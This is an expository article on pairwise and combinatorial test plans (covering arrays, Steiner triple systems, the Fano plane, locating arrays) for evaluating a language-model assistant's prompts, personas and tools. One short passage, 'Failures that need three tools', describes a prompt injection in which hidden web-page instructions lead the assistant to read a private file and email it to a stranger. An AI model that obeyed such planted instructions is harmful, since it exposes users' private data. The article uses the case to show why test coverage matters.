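# Steiner triple systems and pairwise test plans for evaluating language models

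## What it means to cover every pair of conditions

Pairwise testing is a method for choosing which combinations of conditions to test when there are too many to test them all. The tester writes a list of tests in which any two conditions occur together at least once, and accepts that most larger combinations will go untested. Engineers have used the method since the 1980s on compilers, telephone software and web applications. Researchers have since tried it on language models, whose answers can change with the wording of a prompt, the kind of user or the tools available. The mathematics is older, and some of it goes back to a problem about groups of three that a Lancashire clergyman solved in 1847. Mathematicians now call the solutions Steiner triple systems. These systems also cover pairs, but in a different sense from the one most testers have in mind.

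Suppose a company runs a chat assistant on a language model. The company wants to test four versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), three settings of the temperature (a number that controls how random the choice of each word is), five kinds of simulated user and four sets of tools. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 240 combinations. If the company asks 50 questions under each combination, five times each because the answers vary, it has 60,000 answers to judge. Testing in ten languages would raise the number of combinations to 2,400.

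Anything the tester can vary is a *factor*, and the options tried are its *values*. For example, the user persona is a factor, and novice and expert are two of its values. (Statisticians call values "levels", and some software testers call them "settings".) A *test* is a combination of one value for each factor, and a *run* is one execution of a test. A program that always returns the same output needs one run per test, while a language model may need many. An experiment that tries every combination, here all 240, is a *full factorial*.

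However complete its coverage, a test plan includes only the factors and values that the tester chose, and that choice is easy to overlook once the tables appear. Here the tester has reduced temperature, a continuous quantity, to three points and used five personas to represent everybody who might use the assistant. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*, point out that a fault may stay hidden if it involves a factor or value that nobody listed.

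Each run also needs a *pass/fail rule*, the procedure, human or automatic, that decides whether an output counts as a failure. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the problem of knowing the correct result the "most glaring of all" the method's practical obstacles, because a thousand generated inputs are of little help to a tester who cannot tell what the system should do with them. The rule is simple for arithmetic but requires judgment for an assistant's advice to a worried novice. If the rule is wrong, the results are unreliable however well the plan covers the pairs.

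Testing pairs of conditions matters because some failures occur only when two conditions hold at once. NIST gives the example of code that goes wrong only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A tester who starts from normal readings and changes one at a time will miss the failure, because neither change triggers it alone. An effect or failure that depends on two or more factors together, and not on any one alone, is called an *interaction*. For example, an assistant might handle novices well and use web search well, but still pass on bad advice from a web page when a novice asks with search switched on.

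A plan has *pairwise coverage* if every pair of values from two different factors occurs together in at least one test. The assistant with 240 combinations has only 95 such pairs, and each test contains six of them, one for every two of the four factors. Twenty tests are enough to cover all 95. No plan can be shorter, because the five personas and four tool sets form 20 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them.

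### Orthogonal arrays and covering arrays

A smaller case shows how the tables work. Give the assistant three factors with two values each, which makes eight combinations in all, and test these four:

| Test | User | Temperature | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | novice | low | short |
| 2 | novice | high | long |
| 3 | expert | low | long |
| 4 | expert | high | short |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values, each exactly once. An *orthogonal array* is a table in which every combination of values of any *t* factors occurs equally often, and *t* is its *strength*. This table has strength 2 but not strength 3, since four of the eight three-way combinations are missing. If the assistant fails only for an expert at high temperature with the long prompt, all four tests will pass.

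The importance of that gap has been disputed from the start. *Orthogonal Latin Squares* (Mandl, 1985), one of the earliest papers to use such tables on software, described a compiler test with four factors of four values each, which used 16 tests instead of all 256 combinations. Mandl claimed that the short plan yields "about as much useful information as the prohibitively expensive exhaustive testing". Yet any three of the four factors have 64 combinations of values, and 16 tests can cover only 16 of them, so three quarters of the three-way combinations go untested. Mandl argued from knowledge of compilers that many of the missing tests would have repeated what the others had already found. For example, a compiler that recognises two operands as equal when both are 17 is unlikely to fail when both are 18. That assumption is reasonable for a compiler, but it has to be checked for a language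 model.

The demand that all pairs occur *equally often* is expensive, and a tester who is looking for failures seldom needs it. Dropping it gives the *covering array*, a table of tests in which all combinations of values of any *t* factors occur at least once. Every orthogonal array is therefore a covering array as well, including the four tests above. The difference shows as soon as the assistant gets a fourth two-valued factor, say web search on or off. Four tests can no longer cover all the pairs, but five can:

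| Test | User | Temperature | System prompt | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | novice | low | short | off |
| 2 | expert | high | long | off |
| 3 | expert | high | short | on |
| 4 | expert | low | long | on |
| 5 | novice | high | long | on |

One test uses every factor's starting value, and each of the other four keeps one starting value and changes the rest. Some pairs occur twice (expert with high temperature, for instance) and others once. Five tests cannot be divided evenly among the four pairs of values for any two factors, so the table is not an orthogonal array. The smallest orthogonal array for four such factors has eight rows.

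Covering arrays save even more rows over orthogonal arrays when the factors have different numbers of values. For example, four factors with two values each and one with three have 48 possible combinations. An orthogonal array for these factors needs at least 12 rows, because the number of rows must be divisible by both four and six. Kacker and colleagues show a covering array with six rows, made by removing the last two rows from an eight-row orthogonal array for a slightly larger problem.

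Covering arrays are also easier to adapt when some combinations make no sense. If the long system prompt tells the model to cite web pages, testing it with web search off is pointless, so test 2 above can't be used as it stands. But deleting test 2 would also remove two meaningful pairs that no other test covers: the expert with no web search, and high temperature with no web search. Changing its prompt from long to short keeps both, and every other meaningful pair still occurs somewhere in the five tests. The same kind of change would unbalance an orthogonal array.

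The number of tests grows slowly as factors are added. For two-valued factors mathematicians know the exact answer, which Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, traces to two independent proofs from the 1970s. A plan of *N* tests can cover all pairs for as many as

C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉)

factors, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the brackets mean rounding up. Four tests serve three factors, five serve four, six serve ten, and ten serve 126. More values per factor cost more, because two factors with *v* values each already require *v*² tests. Even so, Moura (2017), in *Combinatorial Testing and Covering Arrays*, gives the example of 20 factors with ten values each, where 155 tests cover every pair and the full factorial has 10²⁰.

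Raising the strength also requires more tests. For ten two-valued factors, six tests cover all pairs, and Colbourn prints a table of 13 tests that covers all triples. The full factorial has 1,024 tests.

### Pairs of components switched on together

Suppose that the assistant has seven optional components, such as extra instructions or tools, and that the tester wants every two of them to be on together in some test. A single test with all seven on would achieve this, but it would be very hard to tell which components caused a failure, and the components may not all fit into one prompt. We therefore add a *three-at-a-time limit*, which allows a test to switch on no more than three optional components. Each test then covers at most three pairs, and seven components form 21 pairs, so at least seven tests are necessary.

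A *Steiner triple system* meets that minimum. It is a set of items with a list of three-item groups such that every pair of items lies in exactly one group. Cameron, in *Designs*, introduces the seven-item system through a farm trial. An experimenter has seven varieties of seed and seven farms in different regions, with three plots on each farm. Planting a single variety on each farm would confuse good seed with good soil. Instead, the experimenter plants varieties 1, 2, 3 on one farm, then 1, 4, 5 on another and 1, 6, 7 on a third, which brings variety 1 together with all the rest. The other four farms take care of the pairs that remain:

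| Farm | Varieties |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 5 | 2, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 7 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 6 |

Any two varieties now share exactly one farm, where the experimenter can compare them under the same conditions. This arrangement is the Fano plane, the smallest Steiner triple system with more than one triple.

Steiner triple systems exist only for certain numbers of items, *n*. The triples that contain a given item split the other *n* − 1 items into pairs, so *n* must be odd. Each triple also covers three of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, with no pair covered twice, so the number of triples, *n*(*n* − 1)/6, must be a whole number. These conditions leave 3, 7, 9, 13, 15 and every larger number that gives a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 6, so a tester with eight components cannot use a Steiner triple system.

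The four farms in the table also show how the two kinds of plan are related. Let 2 and 3 stand for the novice and the expert, 4 and 5 for low and high temperature, and 6 and 7 for the short and the long prompt. The four rows are then the four tests of the small orthogonal array. The triples on the other three farms (1, 2, 3 and so on) would each put both values of one factor into the same test, but a simulated user, for example, can't be both a novice and an expert. In Colbourn's general rule, each factor is a group of items, a test can include at most one item from each group, and only pairs from different groups have to appear together. If every test includes an item from every group and each such pair appears together exactly once, the plan is an orthogonal array; if pairs may appear together more than once, it is a covering array.

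People often confuse two aims. Steiner triple systems are for switching on every pair of optional components together in some test, with three components on at a time. Combinatorial testing in practice mostly aims for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values of different factors occurs together in some test, and it uses covering arrays to achieve this. The two aims can require different numbers of tests even when both make sense. Seven components that can each be on or off are also seven two-valued factors, and pairwise coverage requires four cases for each pair: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Six tests can cover all of these, one fewer than the number of triples in the Fano plane, but only because at least one test switches on more than three components. A tester limited to three components at a time needs all seven triples, while a tester without that limit has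 no reason to run a seventh test.

### Origins

Steiner triple systems began as recreational mathematics. W. S. B. Woolhouse posed the problem as a magazine's prize question in 1844, and in 1847 the clergyman Thomas Kirkman proved for exactly which numbers of items a system exists. The systems are named after Jakob Steiner, who raised the same question in Berlin in 1853, unaware of Kirkman's work. The seven-item system is called the Fano plane after Gino Fano, who in 1892 described a finite space of 15 points, 35 lines and 15 planes, each plane with seven points and seven lines, according to Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Historical Overview*. Practical use began in agriculture. *R. A. Fisher, Design Theory, and the Indian Connection* (Rau, 2009) recounts how Fisher worked out the principles of designed experiments in the 1920s from field trials of fertilizers and crops, and how Yates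 in 1936 introduced balanced incomplete block designs, the family that includes the plan for the seven farms. Software testers later adopted designs from crop experiments. Mandl's 1985 paper used orthogonal Latin squares, an older form of orthogonal array, in tests for compilers of the programming language Ada; two of those tests are dated 1980. In 1987 Keizo Tatsumi observed that a software test plan needs each combination only once, need not be balanced, and must leave out invalid combinations. According to Kacker and colleagues, Dalal and Mallows made the connection between software testing and covering arrays clear in 1998.

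## The Fano plane as a plan for testing seven optional components

Suppose the assistant's seven optional components are tools: web search, a calculator, a code runner, a file reader, a calendar, email and a memory of earlier conversations. The triples from the farm trial would test every pair of tools together within the limit of three at a time, but a simple rule produces an equivalent list without any searching. With the tools numbered from 0 to 6, the rule gives one test for each number *i*, using tools *i*, *i* + 1 and *i* + 3. The count wraps around, so 0 follows 6. Mathematicians write the rule as {*i*, *i* + 1, *i* + 3} modulo 7.

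| Test | Numbers | Tools switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3 | web search, calculator, file reader |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | calculator, code runner, calendar |
| 3 | 2, 3, 5 | code runner, file reader, email |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6 | file reader, calendar, memory |
| 5 | 4, 5, 0 | calendar, email, web search |
| 6 | 5, 6, 1 | email, memory, calculator |
| 7 | 6, 0, 2 | memory, web search, code runner |

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one test, which can be checked by hand or seen from the clock face. Going clockwise between the three tools of test 1, it is one step from 0 to 1, two from 1 to 3, three from 0 to 3, four from 3 to 0, five from 3 to 1 and six from 1 to 0, so every distance from one to six occurs exactly once. The other tests are the same pattern rotated around the clock. For example, email (5) is four steps clockwise from the calculator (1). The only four-step distance in the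 pattern is from 3 to 0, and only one rotation moves 3 to 1 and 0 to 5. That rotation gives test 6, the only test containing both tools. The same reasoning works for any two tools.

As the previous section showed, covering all 21 pairs takes at least seven tests when each test includes at most three components. Seven tests are enough only if no pair repeats, so any plan with seven tests is a Steiner triple system. Only one such system exists for seven items, apart from renaming the items, so every seven-test plan is the Fano plane.

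### Other numbers of tools

The Steiner triple system for 15 tools has 15 × 14/6 = 35 tests. A method that dates from 1859 builds them from the seven above. It keeps the seven tests for the old tools, adds eight new tools, and pairs the new ones as in a chess tournament for eight players, with seven rounds of four games in which everyone meets everyone else once. Each old tool gets its own round and is tested with each pair that plays in that round. An old tool meets every new tool once, because every new tool plays one game per round, and two new tools meet once, in their game. The 28 games give 28 tests, which with the seven old ones make 35.

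For numbers of tools that have no Steiner triple system, some pairs have to occur more than once. With eight tools there are 28 pairs, and dividing by three suggests that ten tests might be enough. However, each tool has seven partners and meets at most two of them per test, so it must be on in at least four tests. Eight tools then take up at least 32 places, and ten tests have only 30. The same argument for *n* tools gives a minimum of

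⌈ *n*/3 × ⌈(*n* − 1)/2⌉ ⌉

tests, where the brackets again mean rounding up. Fort and Hedlund (1958), in *Minimal Coverings of Pairs by Triples*, proved that a plan of exactly this length exists for every *n* from 3 upwards. The formula is a special case of the Schönheim bound, which also applies to limits other than three and to combinations larger than pairs.

For eight tools the minimum is 11 tests, and Gordon and Stinson show how to reach it in *Coverings*. They keep the seven Fano triples and add four tests in which the new tool joins tools 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Five pairs then occur twice, and three of them include tool 5. Since the numbering is arbitrary, a tester can give the number 5 to the tool that most needs extra testing.

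| Tools | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tests, three tools at a time | 6 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 19 | 24 | 26 | 33 | 35 |

Going from seven tools to eight adds four tests, but a ninth tool adds only one more. A tester with eight tools who expects to get another soon may as well use the nine-tool plan and leave one place empty until then.

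### Relaxing the limit

Gordon and Stinson's tables show how the minimum for seven items falls under looser limits:

| Most tools on in one test | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tests | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With a limit of five tools per test, three tests are enough. One way is to divide the tools into groups of two, two and three, with each test switching on two of the groups. Any two tools belong to at most two groups, so some test has both on. Raising the limit to six does not reduce the number of tests, because two tests are enough only if one of them has every tool on. If the first test lacks web search and the second lacks email, neither has both. If both lack the same tool, that tool is never tested with any other. With a limit of four, counting places as before gives a minimum of four tests, but five are needed. Seven is one of only four numbers of items for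 which that count gives too low a minimum when the limit is four. For larger problems, the *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026), a public dataset, has the best known plans for up to 99 items and up to 25 at a time.

If any number of components can be on at once, a single test with all seven on is enough to try every pair together. But it covers only "both on", one of the four on/off combinations that pairwise coverage requires for each pair. An assistant may also go wrong because one tool is on and another is off. For example, with the calculator on and the code runner off, it might try to do a large statistical job one sum at a time.

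### All four cases for every pair

If each tool is a factor with the values on and off, the 21 pairs of tools have 84 pairs of values. The seven Fano tests cover all of them. Each tool is on in three tests, because each test pairs it with two of the other six tools and no pairing repeats. Any two tools, such as web search and email, are on together in one test. Of the other six tests, two have only web search on, two have only email on, and two have both off.

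With an eighth test that turns all seven tools on, each pair of tools would be on together in two tests, the same count as for the other three on/off combinations. The eight tests would then be an orthogonal array of strength 2. The eighth test breaks the limit of three tools at a time and covers no new pair of values, but the balance helps in estimating each tool's average effect.

A tester who has given up the limit can do the same job with six tests. Leave every tool off in the first test. Then choose, for each tool, three of the other five tests in which it will be on, and never choose the same three for two tools. There are ten ways to pick three tests out of five, which is more than enough for seven tools. One possible choice gives this plan:

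| Test | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| A | none |
| B | web search, calculator, code runner, file reader |
| C | web search, calculator, calendar, email |
| D | code runner, file reader, calendar, memory |
| E | web search, code runner, email, memory |
| F | calculator, file reader, calendar, email, memory |

Every pair of tools occurs in all four on/off combinations. Each tool is on in three of the five tests from B to F, so any two tools are both on in at least one of them. No two tools have the same three tests, so each is on in some test where the other is off. Both are off in test A.

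Five tests are too few for seven tools, because they can cover at most four. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that swapping on and off for one tool throughout a plan does not change its coverage. We can therefore assume that the first test has every tool off. Each tool is then on in some set of the other four tests. For any two tools, these sets must overlap, so that both tools are on together in some test, and neither set may contain the other, so that each tool is on without the other in some test. A set of one test fails because any set that overlaps it also contains it, and the set of all four fails because it contains every other set. That leaves sets of two and three. All four sets of three can be used together, which covers four tools. Using a set of two rules out the two sets of three that contain it, and at most three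 sets of two can all overlap one another. Checking the few possible mixtures shows that none covers more than four tools.

The formula in the previous section, C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) factors for *N* tests, extends this result to plans of any length. According to Colbourn, Rényi found the answer for even numbers of tests, then Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, found it for all numbers. Their construction, described above, starts with an all-off test and turns each factor on in a different set of ⌈*N*/2⌉ of the remaining tests. Serra and colleagues show that the all-off test is unnecessary when the number of tests is even. It is enough that every factor is on in exactly half the tests and that no two factors have identical or exactly opposite columns.

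Seven tests can cover at most 15 on/off components, since one test switches everything off and there are 15 ways to choose four of the other six. A Steiner triple system on 15 components has 35 tests. For 126 components, a plan needs 2,646 tests if each can switch on only three components, and ten if there is no limit. But in the seven-test plan for 15 components, every test except the all-off one switches on ten components. If each component is a paragraph of instructions, that is a long prompt, and the model may do badly for reasons unrelated to any particular pair. A tester should therefore decide how many components can sensibly be on together before looking for the shortest plan.

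Both constructions also assume that any two tools can be combined. Serra and colleagues note that finding the shortest plan goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs of values are forbidden, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. They offer an exact method based on integer programming and a faster heuristic that often finds the shortest plan. For seven tools and one or two forbidden pairs, a tester can usually repair the table by hand.

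### Failures that need three tools

Seven tools form 35 triples, and the Fano plan's seven tests, with three tools each, cover only seven of them. One of the 28 untested triples is web search, the file reader and email. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions telling the assistant to read a private file and email it to a stranger. The attack needs web search to load the page, the file reader to open the file and email to send it. Each pair of these tools occurs in a test (tests 1, 3 and 5), but all three tests will pass because none has all three tools on. With a limit of three tools per test, each test covers only one triple, so covering all 35 would take 35 tests.

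The six-test plan has more tools on in each test and covers 24 of the 35 triples. It still misses the attack because web search and the file reader are on together only in test B, where email is off. A single test with all seven tools on would cover every triple, but the attack might still fail there, because another tool might distract the model or give it another way to do the task.

### Finding the guilty combination

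When a test fails, the tester wants to know which tools are responsible. Suppose that test 1 of the Fano plan (web search, calculator, file reader) fails and the other six pass. Suppose also that failure depends only on which tools are on, and that a combination that causes one test to fail causes every test containing it to fail. This second assumption is a strong one for a language model, whose answers vary from run to run, but it makes the reasoning easier to follow.

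No single tool can be guilty. Each of the three was on in two other tests, and those passed. Any pair that includes a tool from outside test 1 is also innocent. What remains is the three pairs within the test and the triple as a whole:

- web search and calculator
- web search and file reader
- calculator and file reader
- all three together

Three further tests, each with one of the pairs on and everything else off, show which tools cause the failure. If one test fails, that pair is the cause. If two or three fail, more than one pair causes the failure. If all three pass, the failure needs all three tools. It would be a mistake to add a third tool to one of these tests in order to test something new at the same time. If a test of web search, the calculator and email failed, for example, the tester could not tell whether web search and the calculator had caused the failure again or whether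 it came from the new combination of all three tools.

A tester who believes that only one combination causes the failure can stop as soon as a pair fails. If the four suspect combinations are equally likely, this takes 2.25 more tests on average. No other choice of tests can shorten the worst case, because a test that contains two of the suspect pairs contains all three tools and so repeats the test that failed.

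The pattern of failures also helps identify the cause. If web search alone is broken, all three tests that contain it fail (1, 5 and 7). Suppose instead that only tests 1 and 5 fail. Both contain web search, but test 7 passed with web search on, so web search alone is not the cause. Each failed test must contain its own pair or triple of components that causes a failure when combined. The tester then runs three follow-up tests for each of the two failed tests.

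The counts of values from earlier are useful here as well. A pair such as "web search on, email off" occurs in two of the seven tests, and so does every "both off" pair. If only one test fails, its twin has passed and cleared that pair. So even if a missing tool can cause trouble, the only suspect pairs are the three that are both on. (Three-way combinations that include missing tools are not all cleared. Web search on with the calendar and memory both off, for example, occurs only in test 1.)

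Failures are harder to trace with the six-test plan. If only test B fails, the cause could still be either of two pairs with both tools on, web search with the file reader or the calculator with the code runner. It could also be any of the four triples in that test, or all four tools together. If missing tools can also cause failures, six more pairs are possible causes, including web search on with email off. The six-test plan therefore starts with one fewer test but may require several more later.

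### Locating arrays

Ideally, the list of failed tests would always identify the faulty combination without follow-up tests. *Locating and Detecting Arrays for Interaction Faults* (Colbourn and McClary, 2009) generalizes this aim. The tester first sets *d*, the number of combinations that may be faulty at once, and *t*, the number of factors in each. A table of tests is a *locating array* if no two different sets of *d* such combinations occur in the same set of tests. Different sets of faulty combinations then always produce different lists of failed tests, so the tester can identify the faulty combinations from the list.

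The Fano plan is not a locating array, even if the only fault is in one pair of components that are both on. Test 1 turns on web search, the calculator and the file reader, and no other test turns on any two of them, so a fault in any of the three pairs would make only test 1 fail. The six-test plan cannot always locate the fault either if a faulty pair can include a component that is off. There are then 84 possible pairs of values but only 63 possible nonempty lists of failures, so some pairs must produce the same list.

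Under the three-at-a-time limit, a locating plan needs at least 11 tests, even if we consider only pairs that are both on. Suppose the plan has *N* tests. Two pairs that occur only in the same test can't be told apart, so each test can be the only test for at most one pair. At least 21 − *N* pairs must therefore occur twice or more, which brings the total number of occurrences to at least *N* + 2(21 − *N*) = 42 − *N*. Since *N* tests with three pairs each provide only 3*N* occurrences, 4*N* must be at least 42, so *N* must be at least 11. A tester who runs the Fano plan first and then follows up needs at most nine tests to find a single faulty pair: the original seven and one for each of two of the three suspect pairs, since the third is faulty if the other two pass.

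Colbourn and McClary's other design, the *detecting array*, meets the stricter condition that every combination that isn't faulty must occur in at least one test with no faulty combinations. The tester can then cross out every combination that appears in a passing test, and only the faulty ones will be left. With a locating array that is not detecting, the answer is still unique, but the tester may have to compare the list of failures with many possible sets of faulty combinations to find it.

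Raising the strength of a covering array is one way to get this property. For on/off factors, a plan that covers all triples of values is a detecting array for one faulty pair. Suppose the faulty pair is "web search on, email on" and a harmless pair is "web search on, calculator off". Since the plan covers all triples, some test has web search on, the calculator off and email *off*. That test contains the harmless pair without the faulty one, so it passes, and the tester can rule out the harmless pair. The argument works for any two pairs. If they share no tool, the plan has a test that contains the harmless pair and reverses one value of the faulty pair. If they have different values for the same tool, no test can contain both, so any test containing the harmless pair passes.

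Colbourn's 13-test table for ten on/off factors, which covers all triples, would therefore identify any single faulty pair among the 180 pairs of values. Six tests are enough to detect that such a pair exists. The seven extra tests are useful when the tester must fix the whole plan in advance, for instance because human judges will mark all the answers in one batch. When each result comes back in minutes, it is usually less work to run the six tests and investigate any failures. The 13 tests also give a clear answer only if there is a single faulty pair. If there are two, every test that would have ruled out a harmless pair may fail because it contains one of the faulty pairs, so the harmless pair can't be ruled out.

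## Nine tests for four factors with three values each

The tools in the last section were either on or off. A prompt template or a persona usually has more than two options, and each test must use exactly one of them. Suppose the assistant has four such factors:

| Factor | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | short | long | with examples |
| Temperature | low | medium | high |
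| Persona | novice | expert | sceptic |
| Tool set | none | web search | code runner |

Four factors with three values each make 81 combinations. Any two factors have nine pairs of values, and four factors form six pairs, so a pairwise test plan must cover 54 pairs of values.

A Steiner triple system like the one behind the Fano plan cannot be used here with the twelve values as its items. No such system has twelve items, and each test needs four values, while a triple has only three. Even without these obstacles, the novice and the expert would again share a triple, because every pair of items does.

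### Reading the nine-point system the other way

The Steiner triple system with nine items does solve the problem if the items are the tests. Write the numbers 1 to 9 in a square, with 1, 2, 3 in the top row. The system's twelve triples are the three rows, the three columns and six diagonals, where a diagonal that leaves the square on one side comes back on the other. They fall into four sets of "parallel" triples. The triples in a set have no number in common, and together they include all nine. Each set becomes a factor, and each triple lists the tests that use one of its values:

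| Factor | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template (rows) | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Temperature (columns) | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Persona (diagonals down to the left) | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Tool set (diagonals down to the right) | 1, 5, 9 | 3, 4, 8 | 2, 6, 7 |

Arithmetic gives the same plan. With rows and columns counted from 0, the test in row *x* and column *y* uses template *x*, temperature *y*, persona (*x* + *y*) mod 3 and tool set (*x* + 2*y*) mod 3.

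| Test | Template | Temperature | Persona | Tool set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | low | novice | none |
| 2 | short | medium | expert | code runner |
| 3 | short | high | sceptic | web search |
| 4 | long | low | expert | web search |
| 5 | long | medium | sceptic | none |
| 6 | long | high | novice | code runner |
| 7 | with examples | low | sceptic | code runner |
| 8 | with examples | medium | novice | web search |
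| 9 | with examples | high | expert | none |

Each of the 54 pairs occurs exactly once, because any two values of different factors determine *x* and *y*. For persona *p* = *x* + *y* and tool set *q* = *x* + 2*y*, subtraction gives *y* = *q* − *p*, and then *x* = *p* − *y*. For the expert with web search, both *p* and *q* are 1, so *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which is test 4. The other five pairs of factors can be solved similarly. A plan that covers every pair needs at least nine tests, because any two factors have nine pairs of values and each test covers only one of them.

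The plan is therefore an orthogonal array of strength 2. Its last two columns form a pair of orthogonal Latin squares when written into the square. Mandl used this form to test compilers. Myra Cohen (2004), in *Designing Test Suites for Software Interaction Testing*, uses such a pair to write out nine tests for a disk controller.

Changing one factor at a time would also take nine tests but would cover fewer pairs of values. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997), in *The AETG System*, make the comparison for a telephone switch with four three-valued factors, such as the type of call and who pays for it. One test with every factor at its default covers six pairs. Each of eight further tests changes one value and adds three pairs, for a total of 30 of the 54. The combinatorial plan covers all 54 in nine tests, but it does not resemble normal use, because two thirds of its calls fail to go through.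 Cohen and colleagues suggest adding it to tests based on ordinary traffic. The same advice suits an assistant whose users are mostly novices, since only three of the nine tests involve a novice.

### Why fifteen points do not work

In Colbourn's description of a covering array, each factor divides the tests into classes, one for each value. A plan has pairwise coverage if every class of one factor shares at least one test with every class of any other factor.

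In the nine-test plan, the novice's class is tests 1, 6 and 8. If two of these tests had the same tool set, they would both be in two different triples, which a Steiner triple system does not allow. The novice's tests therefore include each of the three tool sets exactly once.

Some Steiner triple systems on 15 points also split into parallel sets. Kirkman turned this into a puzzle about fifteen schoolgirls who walk out in threes on seven days. Used as a test plan, the 35 triples give 15 tests for seven factors with five values each. But each value occurs in only three tests, so it can be paired with at most three of the five values of another factor. The plan covers only 315 of the 525 pairs. With *n* tests in triples, each factor has *n*/3 values, so pairwise coverage is possible only if *n* is at most nine.

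Factors with five values need classes of five tests. A suitable system on 25 points gives 25 tests for up to six factors. The same kind of plan, with *v*² tests for *v* + 1 factors, exists whenever the number of values *v* is a prime or a power of a prime. Six is neither, and no two Latin squares of order six are orthogonal, so 36 tests cannot cover all the pairs for four factors with six values each.

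### What the nine tests miss

There are four ways to choose three of the four factors, and each choice has 27 combinations of values, which makes 108 value triples. Each test contains four of them. No triple appears in two tests, because no pair of values does. The nine tests therefore cover 36 triples and miss 72, or two thirds. They also miss 72 of the 81 full combinations, though the two counts match only by coincidence.

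Suppose the assistant fails whenever an expert uses the short prompt at low temperature. Only test 1 combines the short prompt with low temperature, and its user is a novice, so all nine tests pass even though the assistant fails on three of the 81 combinations, one for each tool set.

Covering every combination of values for any three factors takes 27 tests, and Myra Cohen gives such a plan for the disk controller. For the assistant, the tester can run every combination of template, temperature and persona, each time choosing the tool set whose number is the sum of the other three numbers, modulo 3. Any three values then determine the fourth. If each test again uses 50 questions, each asked five times, nine tests produce 2,250 answers to judge, 27 produce 6,750 and the full factorial produces 20,250.

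### A fifth factor

Suppose the tester adds a fifth factor, the language of the conversation, with three options. Nine tests can still cover every pair of values for any two factors, but not for all five factors at once. To cover them all, each pair of values would have to occur in exactly one test, so no two tests could agree on more than one factor. Each value would occur in three tests, which form three pairs of tests, so each factor would have nine pairs of tests that agree on it. Four factors use all 36 pairs that nine tests can form, which leaves none for the fifth.

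Ten tests fail for a similar reason. One value of each factor occurs in four tests and the other two in three each, so 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 pairs of tests agree on each factor, which makes 60 agreements for five factors. Ten tests form only 45 pairs, so there must be at least 15 cases in which two tests agree on two factors. But for any two factors, ten tests have to cover nine pairs of values, so only one such case is possible. Five factors form ten pairs, which allows only ten cases in total.

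Eleven tests are enough for five factors with three values each, a result that Myra Cohen credits to Östergård and Applegate. Colbourn describes a method by Meagher and Stevens that produces such a plan from one line of numbers. Rotating the line 2, 0, 0, 0, 1 into all five positions gives five tests. Exchanging 0 and 1 in each of these gives five more, and in the eleventh test every factor has the value 2.

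| Rotated line | Copy with 0 and 1 exchanged |
|---|---|
| 2 0 0 0 1 | 2 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 2 0 0 | 1 0 2 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 2 0 | 1 1 0 2 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 2 | 1 1 1 0 2 |

Because of the rotation, it is enough to check the first column against the second and third. The plan covers 90 distinct pairs of values, but its tests contain 110 pairs in total, so some occur more than once. It is a covering array but no longer an orthogonal one.

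### Unequal numbers of values

When factors have different numbers of values, the minimum number of tests is at least the product of the two largest of those numbers. If the tester goes back to four factors and adds a fourth temperature, this lower limit rises from nine to twelve, and adding three tests to the original nine is enough. All three use the new temperature, and each template, persona and tool set appears in exactly one of them.

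Removing a value from one factor may not reduce the number of tests. If the assistant has only two tool sets, the other factors still need nine tests. Tests 2, 6 and 7, which used the missing tool set, can use either of the others, and the tester can choose whichever seems riskier. To get down to six tests, the tester would have to remove one value from each of three factors.

Reducing the number of tests matters most when each test takes a long time. Myra Cohen's thesis cites a satellite ground system that has three factors with three values each and two factors with two values each. The company's usual strategy took 370.5 hours of testing, and a pairwise plan of 12 tests would have taken 118 hours. The methods in the thesis need only nine tests, the fewest possible.

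### Forbidden combinations

Suppose the long prompt again asks for web citations and makes no sense without tools. Test 5 contains that pair. Deleting the test would also remove five valid pairs: the long prompt with medium temperature, the long prompt with the sceptic, medium temperature with the sceptic, and "no tools" with each of the last two. No other test covers any of them. In the five-test plan of the first section, changing one value was enough. Here two tests have to replace test 5:

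| Test | Template | Temperature | Persona | Tool set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5a | long | medium | sceptic | web search |
| 5b | short | medium | sceptic | none |

The plan now needs ten tests, although it has one fewer pair to cover. Cohen and colleagues also reach ten for their telephone switch when they rule out international calls to free 800 numbers. Nine tests cannot be enough. In a nine-test plan, the long prompt would have to occur exactly three times, once with each persona. The long prompt can be used with only two tool sets, so it would have to repeat one of them. "No tools" would also have to occur three times, but it can be used with only two templates, so it would have to repeat one of those. Covering the eight valid pairs of template and tool set, plus these two repeats, would take ten tests.

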